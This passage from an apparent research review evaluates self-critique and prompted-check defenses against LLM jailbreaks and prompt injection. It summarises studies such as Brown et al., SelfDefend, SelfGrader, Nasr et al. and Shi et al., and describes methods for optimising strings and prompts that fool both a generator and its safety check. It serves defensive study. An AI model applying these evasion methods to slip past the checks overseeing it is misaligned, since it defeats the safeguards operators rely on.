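In SafeBehavior's own tests, four attacks never succeeded and Papillon succeeded at most 8% of the time. In the defense's middle step, the model summarizes the request and the answer, then uses those summaries to choose one of five risk scores (0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1) instead of answering a yes-or-no question. A threshold determines which scores count as uncertain. At the default of 0.3, only 0.5 does. Zhao and colleagues cite the low attack success rates at different thresholds as evidence of stability. But every threshold above 0.25 and up to 0.5 leads to identical decisions, so part of that stability comes from the coarse scale.

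The researchers also tested each step alone. The average success rate of the five attacks was 6% with only request screening, 3% with only the model's judgment of its answer, and 10% with only rewriting. Screening and judgment together stopped everything except 1% of Papillon attacks, which is at least as good as the complete system, so rewriting doesn't seem to have made the system safer. Rewriting is meant to keep borderline answers that a simpler system would refuse, but the experiment could hardly detect such a benefit because the simpler yes-or-no question already produced few false positives. On borderline requests written by GPT-3, its false positive rate was 2% on Qwen and 0% on Mistral, while SafeBehavior had no false positives.

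Zhao and colleagues assume a powerful attacker who can submit any prompt, but the five attacks in their main test came from earlier work and did not target SafeBehavior's checks. A sixth attack, Siege, is somewhat closer to adaptive. It uses a second language model to converse with the target, basing each new message on the replies so far and exploring several branches of the conversation within a fixed budget. However, Siege has no special knowledge of the defense.

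The yes-or-no question failed almost completely against Siege, whose success rate was 74% in the first round and 96% by the third. Zhao and colleagues give no rate for the undefended model, but it can't have been above 100%, so the question lowered the final rate by at most four percentage points. SafeBehavior did much better, holding the rate to 14%. That is again only a lower bound on the rate against an adaptive attacker, because the attacking model didn't deliberately try to manipulate the summaries or the scores.

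### Tests that found less benefit

In the experiments so far, the check usually reduced the attack success rate, though sometimes only slightly. Two studies from 2026 found that defenses helped less, even against attacks not designed to defeat them. Neither study directly tested a self-critique defense against jailbreaks, so their results need careful interpretation.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems*, studied contamination in AI agents that use software tools. An agent is contaminated when a false fact, preference, instruction or persona from an outside source enters its working material and changes its later answers. This is closer to prompt injection than to a jailbreak, and the contaminated answers need not be harmful. One defense was an instruction to check, before responding, that the answer did not adopt anything injected. The model made this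 check in the same conversation that contained the injected material.

| Model | Contaminated answers, no defense | Contaminated answers, self-reflection | Runs per condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75% | 75% | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70% | 80% | 20 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 100% | 80% | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | 55% | 20 |

Wang concludes that self-reflection can backfire, and suggests that Claude Sonnet 4 reaffirmed the injected material when it reviewed its answer. That could be right, but the increase from 70% to 80% is a difference of only two runs out of 20, and the runs are not fully independent because they covered just four scenarios. There is better evidence that self-reflection is unreliable. It had no effect in 100 runs on GPT-4o mini, while Gemini 2.0 Flash improved by nine runs out of 20.

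In another experiment, Wang moved the verification to a separate query that did not contain the contaminated conversation. This reduced contamination by 20% to 79% across eight models, with a median of 36.5%. GPT-4o mini, which had gained nothing from reflecting in the same conversation, went from 50% to 25%, although its different starting rates in the two experiments make the comparison less reliable. The result gives some support to running a check as a fresh query, as Phute and colleagues did, but between 15% and 50% of answers remained contaminated. Wang notes that a fresh query works best on false facts, which a model can compare with what it knows. It can't do this with an injected preference. Harmful content probably falls in between, since models have learned from their safety training what to refuse.

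The other study, *Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026), tested defenses on 100 jailbreak prompts collected from more than 40 public sources. It used six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters and six defenses that alter, filter or monitor what the user sends. None of these defenses uses self-critique, and the researchers deliberately excluded output filters. Their attacker does not know which defense is in place. They justify this by arguing that robustness to adaptive attacks doesn't excuse a defense that fails against off-the-shelf ones.

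With no defense, four of the six models refused all 100 prompts. Phi-4 complied with 24 and Granite 4.1 with 56, for an average attack success rate of 13.3% over the six models. With the five defenses that the researchers tested on single messages, the averages ranged from 10.7% to 16.0%. In 11 of the 30 combinations of model and defense, the attack success rate was higher than with no defense.

The largest increase was for Phi-4, from 24% to 38%, under SmoothLLM, which randomly changes characters in several copies of a request and takes a majority vote over the responses. Pratap and colleagues report that this increase is statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but they did not correct for making 30 comparisons, and chance alone would produce one or two results of that size. The evidence that these defenses did not consistently help is stronger than the evidence that they did harm. The one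 clear improvement was in Granite's rate, which fell from 56% to 28% under a defense that masks parts of the request and has the model fill them in.

The undefended results are perhaps the most useful part of the study for anyone testing a self-critique defense. On the four models that refused everything, any defense that only blocks answers would have had a 0% attack success rate, even if its check never flagged anything. Prompts that have circulated for a while may no longer work on newer models, so a test that uses them can end up measuring the generator's refusals rather than the defense. Experimenters can avoid this by reporting the undefended rate and counting only attacks that succeed without the check.

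The sixth defense, a monitor that reads the whole conversation so far after each turn, was the closest of the six to a self-critique check. Pratap and colleagues tested it on 1,000 conversations per model in which the attacker spread the harmful request over four turns. The attack succeeded in 42% of the conversations. The monitor flagged 12% of the successful attacks and 15% of the failed ones, so its flags gave almost no information about whether the model had complied. DeepSeek-R1, which had refused all 100 single-message prompts, complied in 76% of its conversations.

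The monitor's developers had reported a success rate of 93% on their own benchmark. Pratap and colleagues think the harmful requests in that benchmark were easier to notice turn by turn than the ones they used. Their version of the monitor may also be partly responsible for the lower rate, because the original publication did not specify how to combine scores from successive turns, so they had to choose a rule. Half of their runs used a keyword search to score each turn and half used a language model, and the published totals combine the two. A monitor that used only a language model might have done better than 12%, or it might have given the attacker another model to manipulate.

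## Experiments that aim an attack at the check

A few studies have measured how much an attacker gains by targeting the check directly. The most informative is by Brown and colleagues, who tested the same systems first against attacks that ignored the check and then against attacks meant to defeat it.

### The fixed attack

Brown and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and used small versions of Vicuna, Mistral and Llama 2 as generators. For each generator, they used GCG, the gradient-based search, to find a string that made the model comply when appended to a request. Vicuna, Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-4 served as checks, and each read the request, the answer, or both. The researchers counted an answer as harmful if it contained no refusal words.

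Without a check, the attack succeeded on 95% of requests to Vicuna, 89% of requests to Mistral and 45% of requests to Llama 2. With Vicuna as the generator, the four checks reduced the attack success rate to these levels:

| Text the check read | Vicuna as check | Llama 2 as check | Llama 3 as check | GPT-4 as check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Answer | 0% | 9% | 4% | 7% |
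| Both | 3% | 11% | 1% | 7% |

Checks that read only the request were also almost perfect for the other two generators, missing one attack in total. Checks that read answers did a little worse. GPT-4 had the highest pass rate, passing 15 of the 89 answers that Mistral wrote without refusing. Some of those 15 may not have been mistakes, since an answer can contain no refusal words and still be harmless.

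Vicuna caught all 95 of its own harmful answers, while the other checks each missed between 4 and 9 of them. This gives no support to the shared-weakness view, on which a generator's own model should miss more of its harmful answers than other models do. But Vicuna was also much more likely to flag harmless text, as the next test showed, so this is not a comparison of equally good judges.

The prompted checks also did better than trained ones. With Llama Guard 2, which Meta fine-tuned from Llama 3, as the check, attacks succeeded 8% to 21% of the time, compared with 0% to 3% for Llama 3 itself on the same inputs. OpenAI's moderation service, given only the request, let through 85 of the 95 successful attacks on Vicuna. Brown and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may have made Llama Guard 2 worse at judging unnatural-looking text.

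### Harm or strange text

Brown and colleagues also ran the request checks on 100 harmless requests, such as how to brew a good cup of coffee. The prompted checks flagged at most 2% of them. The researchers then appended the string they had optimized against Vicuna to each request. With the string added, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna flagged all 100 requests, and GPT-4 flagged 68.

A check that blocks a coffee recipe because of the string after it is at least partly detecting strange text. It would have blocked the harmful requests with the same string even if it couldn't recognize harm, so the near-zero rates above are weaker evidence that it can. Vicuna flagged 91% of the harmless requests even when they ended in the meaningless placeholder text from which GCG starts its search, before any optimization. Llama 2 flagged 11% of these, and Llama 3 and GPT-4 flagged none.

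Brown and colleagues point out that it is unclear what a check should do with such inputs, because the string does cause harmful answers when someone attaches it to a different request. Blocking them is probably right for a product, since ordinary users don't type strings like these. But blocking them also suggests that the 0% rates may not carry over to attacks written in normal prose.

Other evidence also suggests that the checks recognize harm. All four flagged every harmful request sent without an attack string. They also caught most of the answers, which usually contained no strange text. *SelfDefend* tested a GPT-4 check on requests from many kinds of attack. With a prompt that asked directly for the harmful part, GPT-4 missed 1% of the GCG requests and no more than 1% of requests from three tools that produce readable text. It missed 10% or 11% from two tools that reword the request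 more freely, and 27% from one that only hints at it. GPT-4 seems to have relied more on whether the harmful aim was visible than on whether the text looked odd.

The figures for the commercial services may contain an error. In the harmless-request test, OpenAI's moderation service reportedly flagged 69% of requests with the optimized string, but it had let through about nine in ten of the successful attacks that used the same kind of string. It would be very strange for a moderation service to flag harmless requests far more often than harmful ones. The figures for the prompted checks don't have this inconsistency.

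### Two ways of attacking both steps

In the first adaptive attack, Brown and colleagues optimized one string to make the generator comply and the check answer "safe". They tried several ways of pursuing both goals, including optimizing half the string for each and optimizing the whole string for a weighted combination of the two. The attack only works when the check reads the request, because the request contains the string.

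The second attack avoids that limit. The attacker finds text that makes the check approve an answer, then instructs the generator to include that text in its answer. This is the situation in the composition argument.

The attacker in Brown and colleagues' experiment in effect had white-box access to Vicuna and Llama 2, because GCG needs gradients, although they describe the attacker as someone who can only send queries. They optimized the strings on a separate set of 100 requests and tested them on the original 100.

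The table gives the most successful version of each attack. Vicuna and Llama 2 checked their own answers, and GPT-4 checked Vicuna's. The pass rate is the attack success rate divided by the share of requests the generator complied with.

| Check | Text it read | Attack | Generator complied | Attack success rate | Pass rate of the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | Request | One string for both steps | 61% | 59% | 97% |
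| Vicuna | Answer | Text carried into the answer | 67% | 67% | 100% |
| Vicuna | Both | One string for both steps | 57% | 49% | 86% |
| Vicuna | Both | Text carried into the answer | 80% | 21% | 26% |
| Llama 2 | Request | One string for both steps | 27% | 27% | 100% |
| Llama 2 | Answer | Text carried into the answer | 23% | 21% | 91% |
| Llama 2 | Both | One string for both steps | 66% | 44% | 67% |
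| Llama 2 | Both | Text carried into the answer | 48% | 6% | 13% |
| GPT-4 | Both | One string for both steps | 43% | 10% | 23% |

When Vicuna read only requests, it blocked all 95 of the successful fixed attacks but passed 59 of the 61 that targeted it. When it read only answers, it again caught all 95 fixed attacks but passed all 67 that carried the attacker's text. Vicuna's ability to recognize harm was the same against fixed and targeted attacks, but the fixed attacks weren't designed to interfere with it.

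Vicuna's results when it read both texts show why a defense should be tested with more than one adaptive attack. With text carried into the answer, Vicuna passed only 21 of 80, perhaps because it could also see the harmful request. If Brown and colleagues had stopped there, reading both would have looked by far the safest choice. But the single string got 49 of 57 past the same check. An attacker will use whichever attack works best, so the fair comparison is between 59%, 67% and 49% for the three placements. Reading both is still the safest, but by a much smaller margin.

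GPT-4 had the most encouraging result, but nobody optimized an attack against it. Brown and colleagues apparently reused the strings they had made for Vicuna, since GPT-4's gradients aren't public and the generator complied at identical rates in the corresponding GPT-4 and Vicuna tests. The 23% pass rate therefore measures how often text made to fool a small open model also fools GPT-4. Brown and colleagues say that the attack raised the success rate from 0% to 10%, but in their own results for the fixed attack, the rate was already 7% when GPT-4 read both texts. The pass rate rose more clearly, from 7 of 95 to 10 of 43, but with so few answers the true rate under this attack could be about 13% to 38%.

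### Why the attack on the generator got weaker

Vicuna complied with 95% of requests under the fixed attack but with only 43% to 80% under the adaptive ones in the table. For the single string, this is probably because the same string has to both work on the generator and fool the check. If half the string is used to fool the check, only half is left for the generator, and if every part serves both goals, a change that helps with one can hurt the other.

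The attack that carries text into the answer has a different drawback, because the generator also has to copy that text. Brown and colleagues call this attack finicky. Vicuna reproduced the text aimed at its own check in 97% of attempts when the check read both the prompt and the answer, but it reproduced the text aimed at Llama Guard 2 in only 53%. An attacker could presumably search for text that is both effective and easy to copy.

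When Vicuna read only answers, the attack success rate fell from 95% to 67%, entirely because the generator complied less often. The check blocked nothing, so in the terms of the composition argument, the probability that it approves the answer was 1 in this sample. The operator's only protection was the difficulty of getting the generator to do two things at once.

Llama 2 did not follow the same pattern. The original attack made it comply with 45% of requests, but joining one string aimed at the generator to another aimed at the check raised that to 66%. Two other pairs of strings gave 51% and 32%. Brown and colleagues think separately optimized strings can interact in unexpected ways. The 66% result also means that an attacker could do better than 45% against Llama 2 without a check, so 45% is a poor baseline for judging what the check contributed.

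The check also seems to have been easier to attack than the generator. In a run where Brown and colleagues alternated between the two goals during optimization, success against the check quickly reached its maximum of about 25%, while success against the generator built up more slowly. This counts against the separate-task argument, because Brown and colleagues had regarded a string that also defeats classification as a far stronger attack, yet they found one by changing little more than the objective.

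### How much protection remained

Brown and colleagues still recommend the defense. They argue that even their best attacks succeeded less often than an attack on an undefended generator, and that the attacker has to do extra work to target the check. They also found that Llama Guard 2 and the commercial moderation services often did worse than prompted checks. Self-critique is also easy to set up because it needs no training.

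Part of the first argument applies to any check that can only block answers. Such a check can't make a system more vulnerable to the same input, however poor the check is. Comparing the best attack on the whole system with the best attack on the generator alone is more informative. For Vicuna, the best attack succeeded 67% of the time against the whole system and 95% against the generator alone. For Llama 2, the rates were 44% and at least 66%. By this measure, adding a check on the generator's own answers or requests prevented roughly a third of successful attacks if the operator chose the placement most favorable to the attacker.

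Preventing a third is useful, and a better placement would prevent more. But it is far less than the near-total protection in the fixed test, and Brown and colleagues say their attacks are not the strongest possible and were not meant to be. The attacker also needed only modest extra work. Optimizing a string took about four hours on one GPU, and the attacker could then reuse it on other requests.

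Other attacks came closer to removing the protection altogether. *PRP* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2024) had Vicuna-33B check its own answers. Targeting the check raised the attack success rate from 52% to between 84% and 90%, compared with 88% without the check. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) attacked a system with prompted checks on both requests and answers. Those checks had reduced the success rate of existing attacks to 0%, but the new attack reached 71% on unambiguously dangerous requests.

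These results suggest that an attack that has to fool both steps need not be much weaker than an attack on the generator alone. It is sometimes weaker, as with Vicuna in the tests by Brown and colleagues, but the size of the gap depends on how well the attacker combines the parts of the attack. Attackers with larger budgets, or skilled people working by hand, may narrow the gap further.

### Prompted and tuned checks in SelfDefend

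*SelfDefend* tests prompted checks and then trained ones. Both kinds read the request while the generator is writing its answer, and the system holds the answer back until the check approves. The prompted checks faced ten published kinds of attack. With GPT-4, the direct prompt reduced the average success rate from 32% to 5%. With GPT-3.5, the same prompt reduced it only from 65% to 60%, while the prompt that first asks for the user's intent reduced it to 24%. The wording of the prompt can evidently matter a great deal for a weaker model.

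The adaptive tests covered only the trained versions. The researchers collected GPT-4's verdicts on almost 39,000 requests and fine-tuned Llama 2 7B to imitate them, training one model to use the direct prompt and another to use the intent prompt. These models still answer the same questions, but they are not self-critique defenses in the strict sense because they have had extra training. The researchers attacked them in three ways.

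The first scheme used PAIR, TAP and LLM-Fuzzer, three tools in which a language model writes jailbreak prompts and revises them based on the responses. These tools were run against the complete system instead of the generator alone, as in the main experiments, so a prompt that the check blocked counted as a failure and the tool could try another. Averaged over the three tools and four generators, the attack success rate rose from 11% to 17% with the direct check and from 12% to 16% with the intent check. The largest increases were for PAIR with the direct check, from 7% to 22% on GPT-3.5 and from 12% to 27% on Mistral.

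This is a useful measure of how much a small amount of adaptation helps an attacker, because both conditions used the same tools. But the tools attacked the system as a single black box, with no information about the check's prompt and no separate strategy for fooling the check.

In the second scheme, the attacker optimized separate parts of one prompt against the generator and the check. The generator was Llama 2 7B. The results for each method were:

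| Method | Direct check: generator complied | Direct check: attack success rate | Intent check: generator complied | Intent check: attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43% | 32% | 47% | 4% |
| RLbreaker | 100% | 15% | 83% | 2% |
| LLM-Fuzzer | 76% | 11% | 76% | 1% |

RLbreaker uses reinforcement learning to train a program that searches for effective prompts. *SelfDefend* reports average results of 19% for the direct check and 2% for the intent check, and calls them encouraging. The 19% average obscures a serious weakness against GCG, where the direct check passed 32 of the 43 harmful answers (74%). The fixed version of GCG had succeeded against the same system only 4% of the time. Aiming GCG at the check made it eight times as successful overall, even though the generator complied less often.

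The intent check looks much stronger, but the attack on it may have been poor. The adaptive GCG attack succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 9% for the fixed version. An adaptive attacker can always fall back on an attack that ignores the check, so an adaptive result below the fixed one is a sign that the attack needs more work. One possible cause is that the researchers optimized the prompt to make the check write a summary naming the original harmful goal and then declare the request acceptable. Those two statements contradict each other, so a model may be unlikely to write both, and the attack needed only the approval.

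The third scheme left out the generator and attacked the checks alone. It also included the yes-or-no question of Phute and colleagues and the original Llama Guard:

| Check | Fooled by GCG | Fooled by RLbreaker |
|---|---|---|
| LLM Self Defense (yes-or-no question) | 99% | 82% |
| Llama Guard | 100% | 74% |
| Tuned direct check | 8% | 0% |
| Tuned intent check | 9% | 0% |

The 99% figure weakens the case for the simplest kind of self-critique. Phute and colleagues had found a pass rate of about 2% on the answers they collected. Neither figure is an attack success rate for a complete system, because the attacker would still need to make the generator comply and include the misleading text in its answer. Brown and colleagues showed that this is possible, at least with small open models.

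The low rates for the tuned checks are less convincing. In the second scheme, GCG got 32% of requests past both the generator and the direct check. Fooling the direct check alone should be easier, yet GCG apparently managed it only 8% of the time. In a separate test, a black-box prompt injection tool, which could see the checks' outputs but not their weights, fooled the direct check on 21% of harmful requests and the intent check on 17%. In their work on image classifiers, Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a black-box attack beats a white-box one, because the attacker with more information should do at least as well.

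The comparison therefore gives good evidence that an optimized attack can fool a check that asks a plain yes-or-no question, and weaker evidence that training on GPT-4's verdicts prevents this. Training alone isn't enough, because Llama Guard was trained too and GCG fooled it every time. *SelfDefend* attributes the difference to the order of the task. Its checks identify the harmful part or intention before they give a verdict, while Llama Guard gives the verdict first. That could be part of the explanation, but the experiment didn't vary the order separately from the training data.

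### A check that gives grades

If an attacker can make a check output one particular word, a natural response is to stop relying on one word. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SelfGrader*, ask a model to grade each request instead, using only a prompt with example requests and grades. By default, the generator's own model does the grading. The system doesn't wait for the model to write a grade. It reads the probabilities that the model assigns to the possible grades and calculates their average:

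expected grade = Σ v × p(v)

Here v runs over the available grades, usually 0 to 100, and p(v) is the probability of each. The model does this twice, with one prompt that asks how dangerous the request is and another that asks how safe it is. Call the two averages D and S. The system reverses the safety grade and takes the mean:

risk score = ½ × D + ½ × (100 − S)

It blocks the request if the score is above 50. With these default settings, the rule simplifies to blocking a request whenever D is greater than S. For example, a danger grade of 62 and a safety grade of 40 give a score of 61, so the system blocks the request. (The system also discards the least likely grades before averaging, which doesn't change the basic idea.)

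Zhang, Hu and colleagues tested this check with a random search that looks for a string to append to a request. The search tried to make each check output the token that signals approval: "0" for the danger grade in SelfGrader, "safe" for Llama Guard and "No" for SelfDefend. The researchers then added the strings to 1,000 jailbreak prompts from online communities. The table compares the share of all these prompts that each check let through, including those the generator would have refused:

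| Check | Passed without the string | Passed with the string | Attack success rate with the string |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 56.2% | 47.1% | 5.7% |
| SelfDefend, direct prompt | 26.0% | 29.2% | 2.3% |
| SelfGrader | 1.3% | 0% | 0% |

SelfGrader blocked every prompt, but this doesn't show that it is robust, because the attack barely worked against any check. The attack made Llama Guard block more prompts than before, although GCG had fooled the original Llama Guard every time in the *SelfDefend* experiment. Zhang, Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the strings added little and suggest that the long instructions and examples around the request weakened their effect.

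The goal of the search was also badly matched to SelfGrader's rule. A grade of 0 means that a request is completely safe on the danger scale but extremely dangerous on the safety scale. If a string pushes the model toward "0" under both prompts and lowers each average by 20 points, D − S stays the same, and so does the decision. Using two opposite questions therefore has a real advantage, because it cancels out any crude push toward a particular number. But an attacker who knows the rule would try to change the final score, and the random search did not do that.

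The low success rates are also due in large part to the generator. With no defense, the same 1,000 prompts succeeded against Llama 3 8B only 7.8% of the time, and the average success rate over the six main types of attack was 10%. SelfGrader reduced that average to 0.1%. It flagged about 2% of harmless requests on average, and 6.3% in a set chosen because they look harmful.

Vicuna-13B was a harder test because it is much easier to jailbreak. SelfGrader reduced the average success rate from 55% to 7%, but the community prompts still succeeded 25% of the time, compared with 47% without a defense. The check therefore passed more than half of the attacks that worked on the generator, even though no one had optimized a string against it. Vicuna could use only ten grades because of how it splits numbers into tokens, but that probably isn't the main problem, since only 0.3% of these attacks succeeded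 against Llama 3 with ten grades. Vicuna may be a worse judge than Llama 3.

Much of the check's ability to detect attacks comes from the examples in its prompt. When Zhang, Hu and colleagues removed them on Llama 3, the share of attack prompts that the check let through rose from 2.5% to 70%. The attack success rate rose from 0.1% to 7.3%, not far below the 10% rate without the defense. Asking only about safety also weakened the check badly, while asking only about danger made it block 29% of harmless requests.

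The best evidence for SelfGrader comes from three attacks that revise their prompts as they run. On Llama 3, TAP succeeded 14% of the time without a defense and 6% with SelfGrader, and LLM-Fuzzer's success rate fell from 49% to 2%. X-Teaming uses several cooperating language models to plan a conversation and adjust it as it goes, and its success rate fell from 91% to 0%. X-Teaming still succeeded 59% and 22% of the time against SelfDefend's two checks, so it was strong enough to expose differences between defenses.

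It is less clear how much these attacks adapted to the check. According to the main description, they responded to feedback from both the generator and the check, but the setup details include only feedback from the generator. If X-Teaming received no feedback on which messages SelfGrader had blocked, the 0% rate shows that the check could recognize conversations designed to persuade Llama 3. An attacker who saw those refusals could keep changing the conversation until it passed the check.

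## Red-teaming with large budgets and human attackers

Other researchers have put far more effort into red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) than Brown and colleagues, who did not look for the strongest possible attack on self-critique. Some used tens of thousands of queries on a single attack, and others recruited hundreds of people to compete for prizes. Most of this work concerns prompt injection, and many of the defenses are only similar to self-critique, so the results may not apply directly to self-critique jailbreak defenses. However, one team at Google DeepMind attacked a self-critique check directly.

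### Twelve defenses and four kinds of attack

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked twelve defenses in 2025. The developers of most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

Every attack repeats the same loop: propose an input, score the system's response, keep the most promising attempts and revise them. Nasr and colleagues used four versions:

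- GCG, the gradient-based search, uses white-box access to replace individual tokens.
- A reinforcement learning attack trains a language model to write the inputs. The model gets five tries per session and sees the response and score after each one. Training then favors whatever scored best across 32 sessions.
- A search attack keeps a pool of earlier attempts. One language model rewrites them and another grades the results from 1 to 10, for up to 800 queries.
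- People write and revise the inputs themselves.

For each defense, the researchers chose the attacks they expected to work best. They generally followed the test procedure from each defense's original paper, so the success rates can't be used to rank the defenses. They also checked the successful attacks by hand, because an automated attack can learn to exploit flaws in the scorer.

Only two of the twelve defenses, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks. RPO adds a defensive prompt that its developers optimized against known attacks. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against RPO 98% of the time and the gradient attack 96%. Circuit Breakers retrains the model, and the reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it every time. Nasr and colleagues noticed no difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without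 defensive prompts. A defensive prompt seems to add no separate obstacle for the attacker, whereas a self-critique check at least requires the attacker to get past a second query.

### Detectors and second runs

The other ten defenses guard against prompt injection. Nasr and colleagues tested most of them in AgentDojo, a simulated environment where a model uses tools such as email and calendars on a user's behalf. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Protect AI, PIGuard and PromptGuard are small classifiers trained to detect injected instructions. Model Armor is a Google product for the same purpose, and its design is not public. MELON runs the model twice and compares the results.

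The table compares AgentDojo's standard fixed attack with the search attack. The last column gives the share of AgentDojo's user tasks that the system completed.

| Defense | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search attack | GPT-5 Mini, search attack | Gemini 2.5 Pro, user tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
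| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defense, so a 0% success rate on that model would not be evidence that a defense works. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time.

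On Gemini, three of the four detectors stopped at most a tenth of the search attacks. PIGuard stopped 29%, but it reduced the share of tasks Gemini completed from 74% to 39%. Nasr and colleagues consider it unclear whether detectors would still resist attacks if an operator tuned them to an acceptable false positive rate. PIGuard also slowed the attacker, raising the median number of queries before the first success on Gemini from 13 to 46, not counting scenarios where the search never succeeded.

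With GPT-5 Mini, the attack did slightly better against Protect AI (81%) than with no defense (75%), but the detector probably didn't help the attacker. Nasr and colleagues left out some attack goals when they tested the detector, and they report that the search's results vary a lot from run to run, so differences of a few points in the table mean little.

MELON more closely resembles self-critique. It runs the model twice, first on the user's request as usual and then with the request replaced by a neutral instruction to summarize the material that the tools returned. If the model tries to take the same action in both runs, such as sending an email, the action probably came from the material and not from the user, so MELON flags it. A search attack that did not use knowledge of this design succeeded 76% of the time on Llama 3.3 70B, because it happened to find inputs that misled only the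 first run. Using knowledge of the design raised the rate to 95%, so keeping the design secret would have prevented relatively few attacks.

Another defense, Data Sentinel, uses a fine-tuned language model as its detector. The detector must repeat a secret word while ignoring the untrusted text, and failing to repeat it counts as a sign of an attack. The reinforcement learning attack did badly at first, so a researcher who stopped early would have concluded that the defense worked. The attack improved sharply once it had found a few partial successes to build on, and it eventually made the system perform the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

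### Human attackers

For the human part of the study, Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. Participants wrote text to inject into material the model would read, watched the model's reasoning and actions, and learned whether the attack had worked. Although they didn't know that some challenges included defenses, participants beat every challenge, with 265 successful attacks against Spotlighting, 178 against Prompt Sandwiching and 69 against MELON.

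People and the automated search both attempted the same 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each scenario, while the search succeeded in 69% with 800 queries per scenario. This comparison favors the people, because up to several hundred of them worked independently on a scenario, while the search had only one run. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, about two scenarios more than the search, and the other two did worse than the search.

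A typical participant was therefore not clearly better than the software. But the 100% figure is probably more relevant to an operator, because many people can attack a public product, and one person who finds a working attack can share it.

The share of individual submissions that succeeded gives a very different impression. With Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, MELON reduced that share from 11.1% to 0.4%, which looks like strong protection, but participants still beat the challenge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8% when PromptGuard was present. PromptGuard only blocks attacks, so it can't have caused the increase. The contest rewarded the shortest working text, which gave people who had already succeeded a reason to keep submitting variations, and different people may have attempted the two challenges.

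Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies give human red-teamers the details of any defense, but they did not do so in their own competition. Informed participants might have beaten its challenges more quickly, although they could hardly have beaten more of them. The organizers of *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public competition to attack a simulated email assistant, told participants which defenses were in place. They then strengthened the defenses in response to successful attacks and ran a second round.

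### How far these results apply to self-critique

None of the twelve defenses is strictly a self-critique defense, so the exact percentages do not carry over to self-critique defenses, and the differences go in both directions.

Recognizing harm may be easier than recognizing an injection. An instruction to send a friendly email is harmless in itself and is an attack only because the user didn't ask for it. A successful jailbreak has to produce harmful text, which a check on the answer can look for. The detectors are also much less capable than the models that usually run self-critique checks. The version of PromptGuard in the competition has 86 million parameters, while even small general-purpose models have billions.

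Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, consider prompt injections harder to optimize than jailbreaks because an injection usually has to cause one particular action and the attacker controls only part of the input. Someone attempting a jailbreak writes the whole request, and many different harmful answers would count as success.

An attacker could use the same attack loop against a prompted check with few changes, because it needs only the system's responses and some measure of progress. Progress might be slower, because the search attack on the detectors received their confidence scores as well as their verdicts, and many prompted checks return only a verdict. MELON relies on a second run of the same model, and attackers found single pieces of text that got the result they wanted from both runs. Self-critique has the same weakness,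 according to the composition argument.

A prompted check is unlikely to keep the attack success rate near zero against large attack budgets and human red-teamers. The rate could rise only modestly, reach the undefended level, or land anywhere in between, and only a direct test can show how far it would rise.

### Self-reflection on Gemini

Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind come closest to such a test. They attacked their own company's model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, in conversations that contained a made-up passport number. The user asked for a summary of a calendar event. The attacker, who controlled the event's text, tried to make Gemini write the passport number into the event's description.

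One of the eight defenses was self-reflection, which Shi and colleagues attribute partly to Phute and colleagues. The same model judged whether the text from the calendar and its own possible response amounted to a successful prompt injection. This is a prompted self-check for injection rather than harm. An attack counted as a success only if it worked and the check missed it.

The researchers used three attack methods. In Actor Critic, one model proposes attack text and another suggests improvements, based on the probability that Gemini will take the action the attacker wants. Beam Search uses the same probabilities to choose which random tokens to add to a plain instruction. TAP uses only Gemini's outputs. The researchers optimized the attacks against Gemini without a defense for the fixed test, and with self-reflection in place for the adaptive test.

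| Attack | No defense | Self-reflection, fixed attack | Self-reflection, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.8% | 44.2% | 54.6% |
| Beam Search | 98.6% | 21.2% | 66.2% |
| TAP | 100% | 18.0% | 26.0% |

Each rate is for the single best attack text that the method found, tested on conversations that were not used during optimization. An attacker could therefore send the same text to many users.

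All three methods succeeded more often once they took self-reflection into account, and Beam Search's success rate tripled. The highest success rate among them rose from 44% with fixed attacks to 66%, compared with nearly 100% against the undefended model, so self-reflection still stopped about a third of attacks by the most successful method. That is close to the worst-case share in Brown and colleagues' experiment, but the models, goals and attacks were too different to draw much from the similarity.

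The true rate against a skilled attacker could be higher than 66%. Adaptive attacks did worse than fixed ones in 8 of the 24 pairings of eight defenses with three attack methods. The largest drop was against another prompted check, in which a separate model read the calendar text and Gemini's response. The Actor Critic attack succeeded against this check 68% of the time in its fixed version and 5% in its adaptive version. An attacker could have used the fixed version, so 68% is the more realistic figure. Shi and colleagues suspect that some defenses gave the optimization poor feedback without making the model safer. Poor feedback may also have weakened the attacks on self-reflection.

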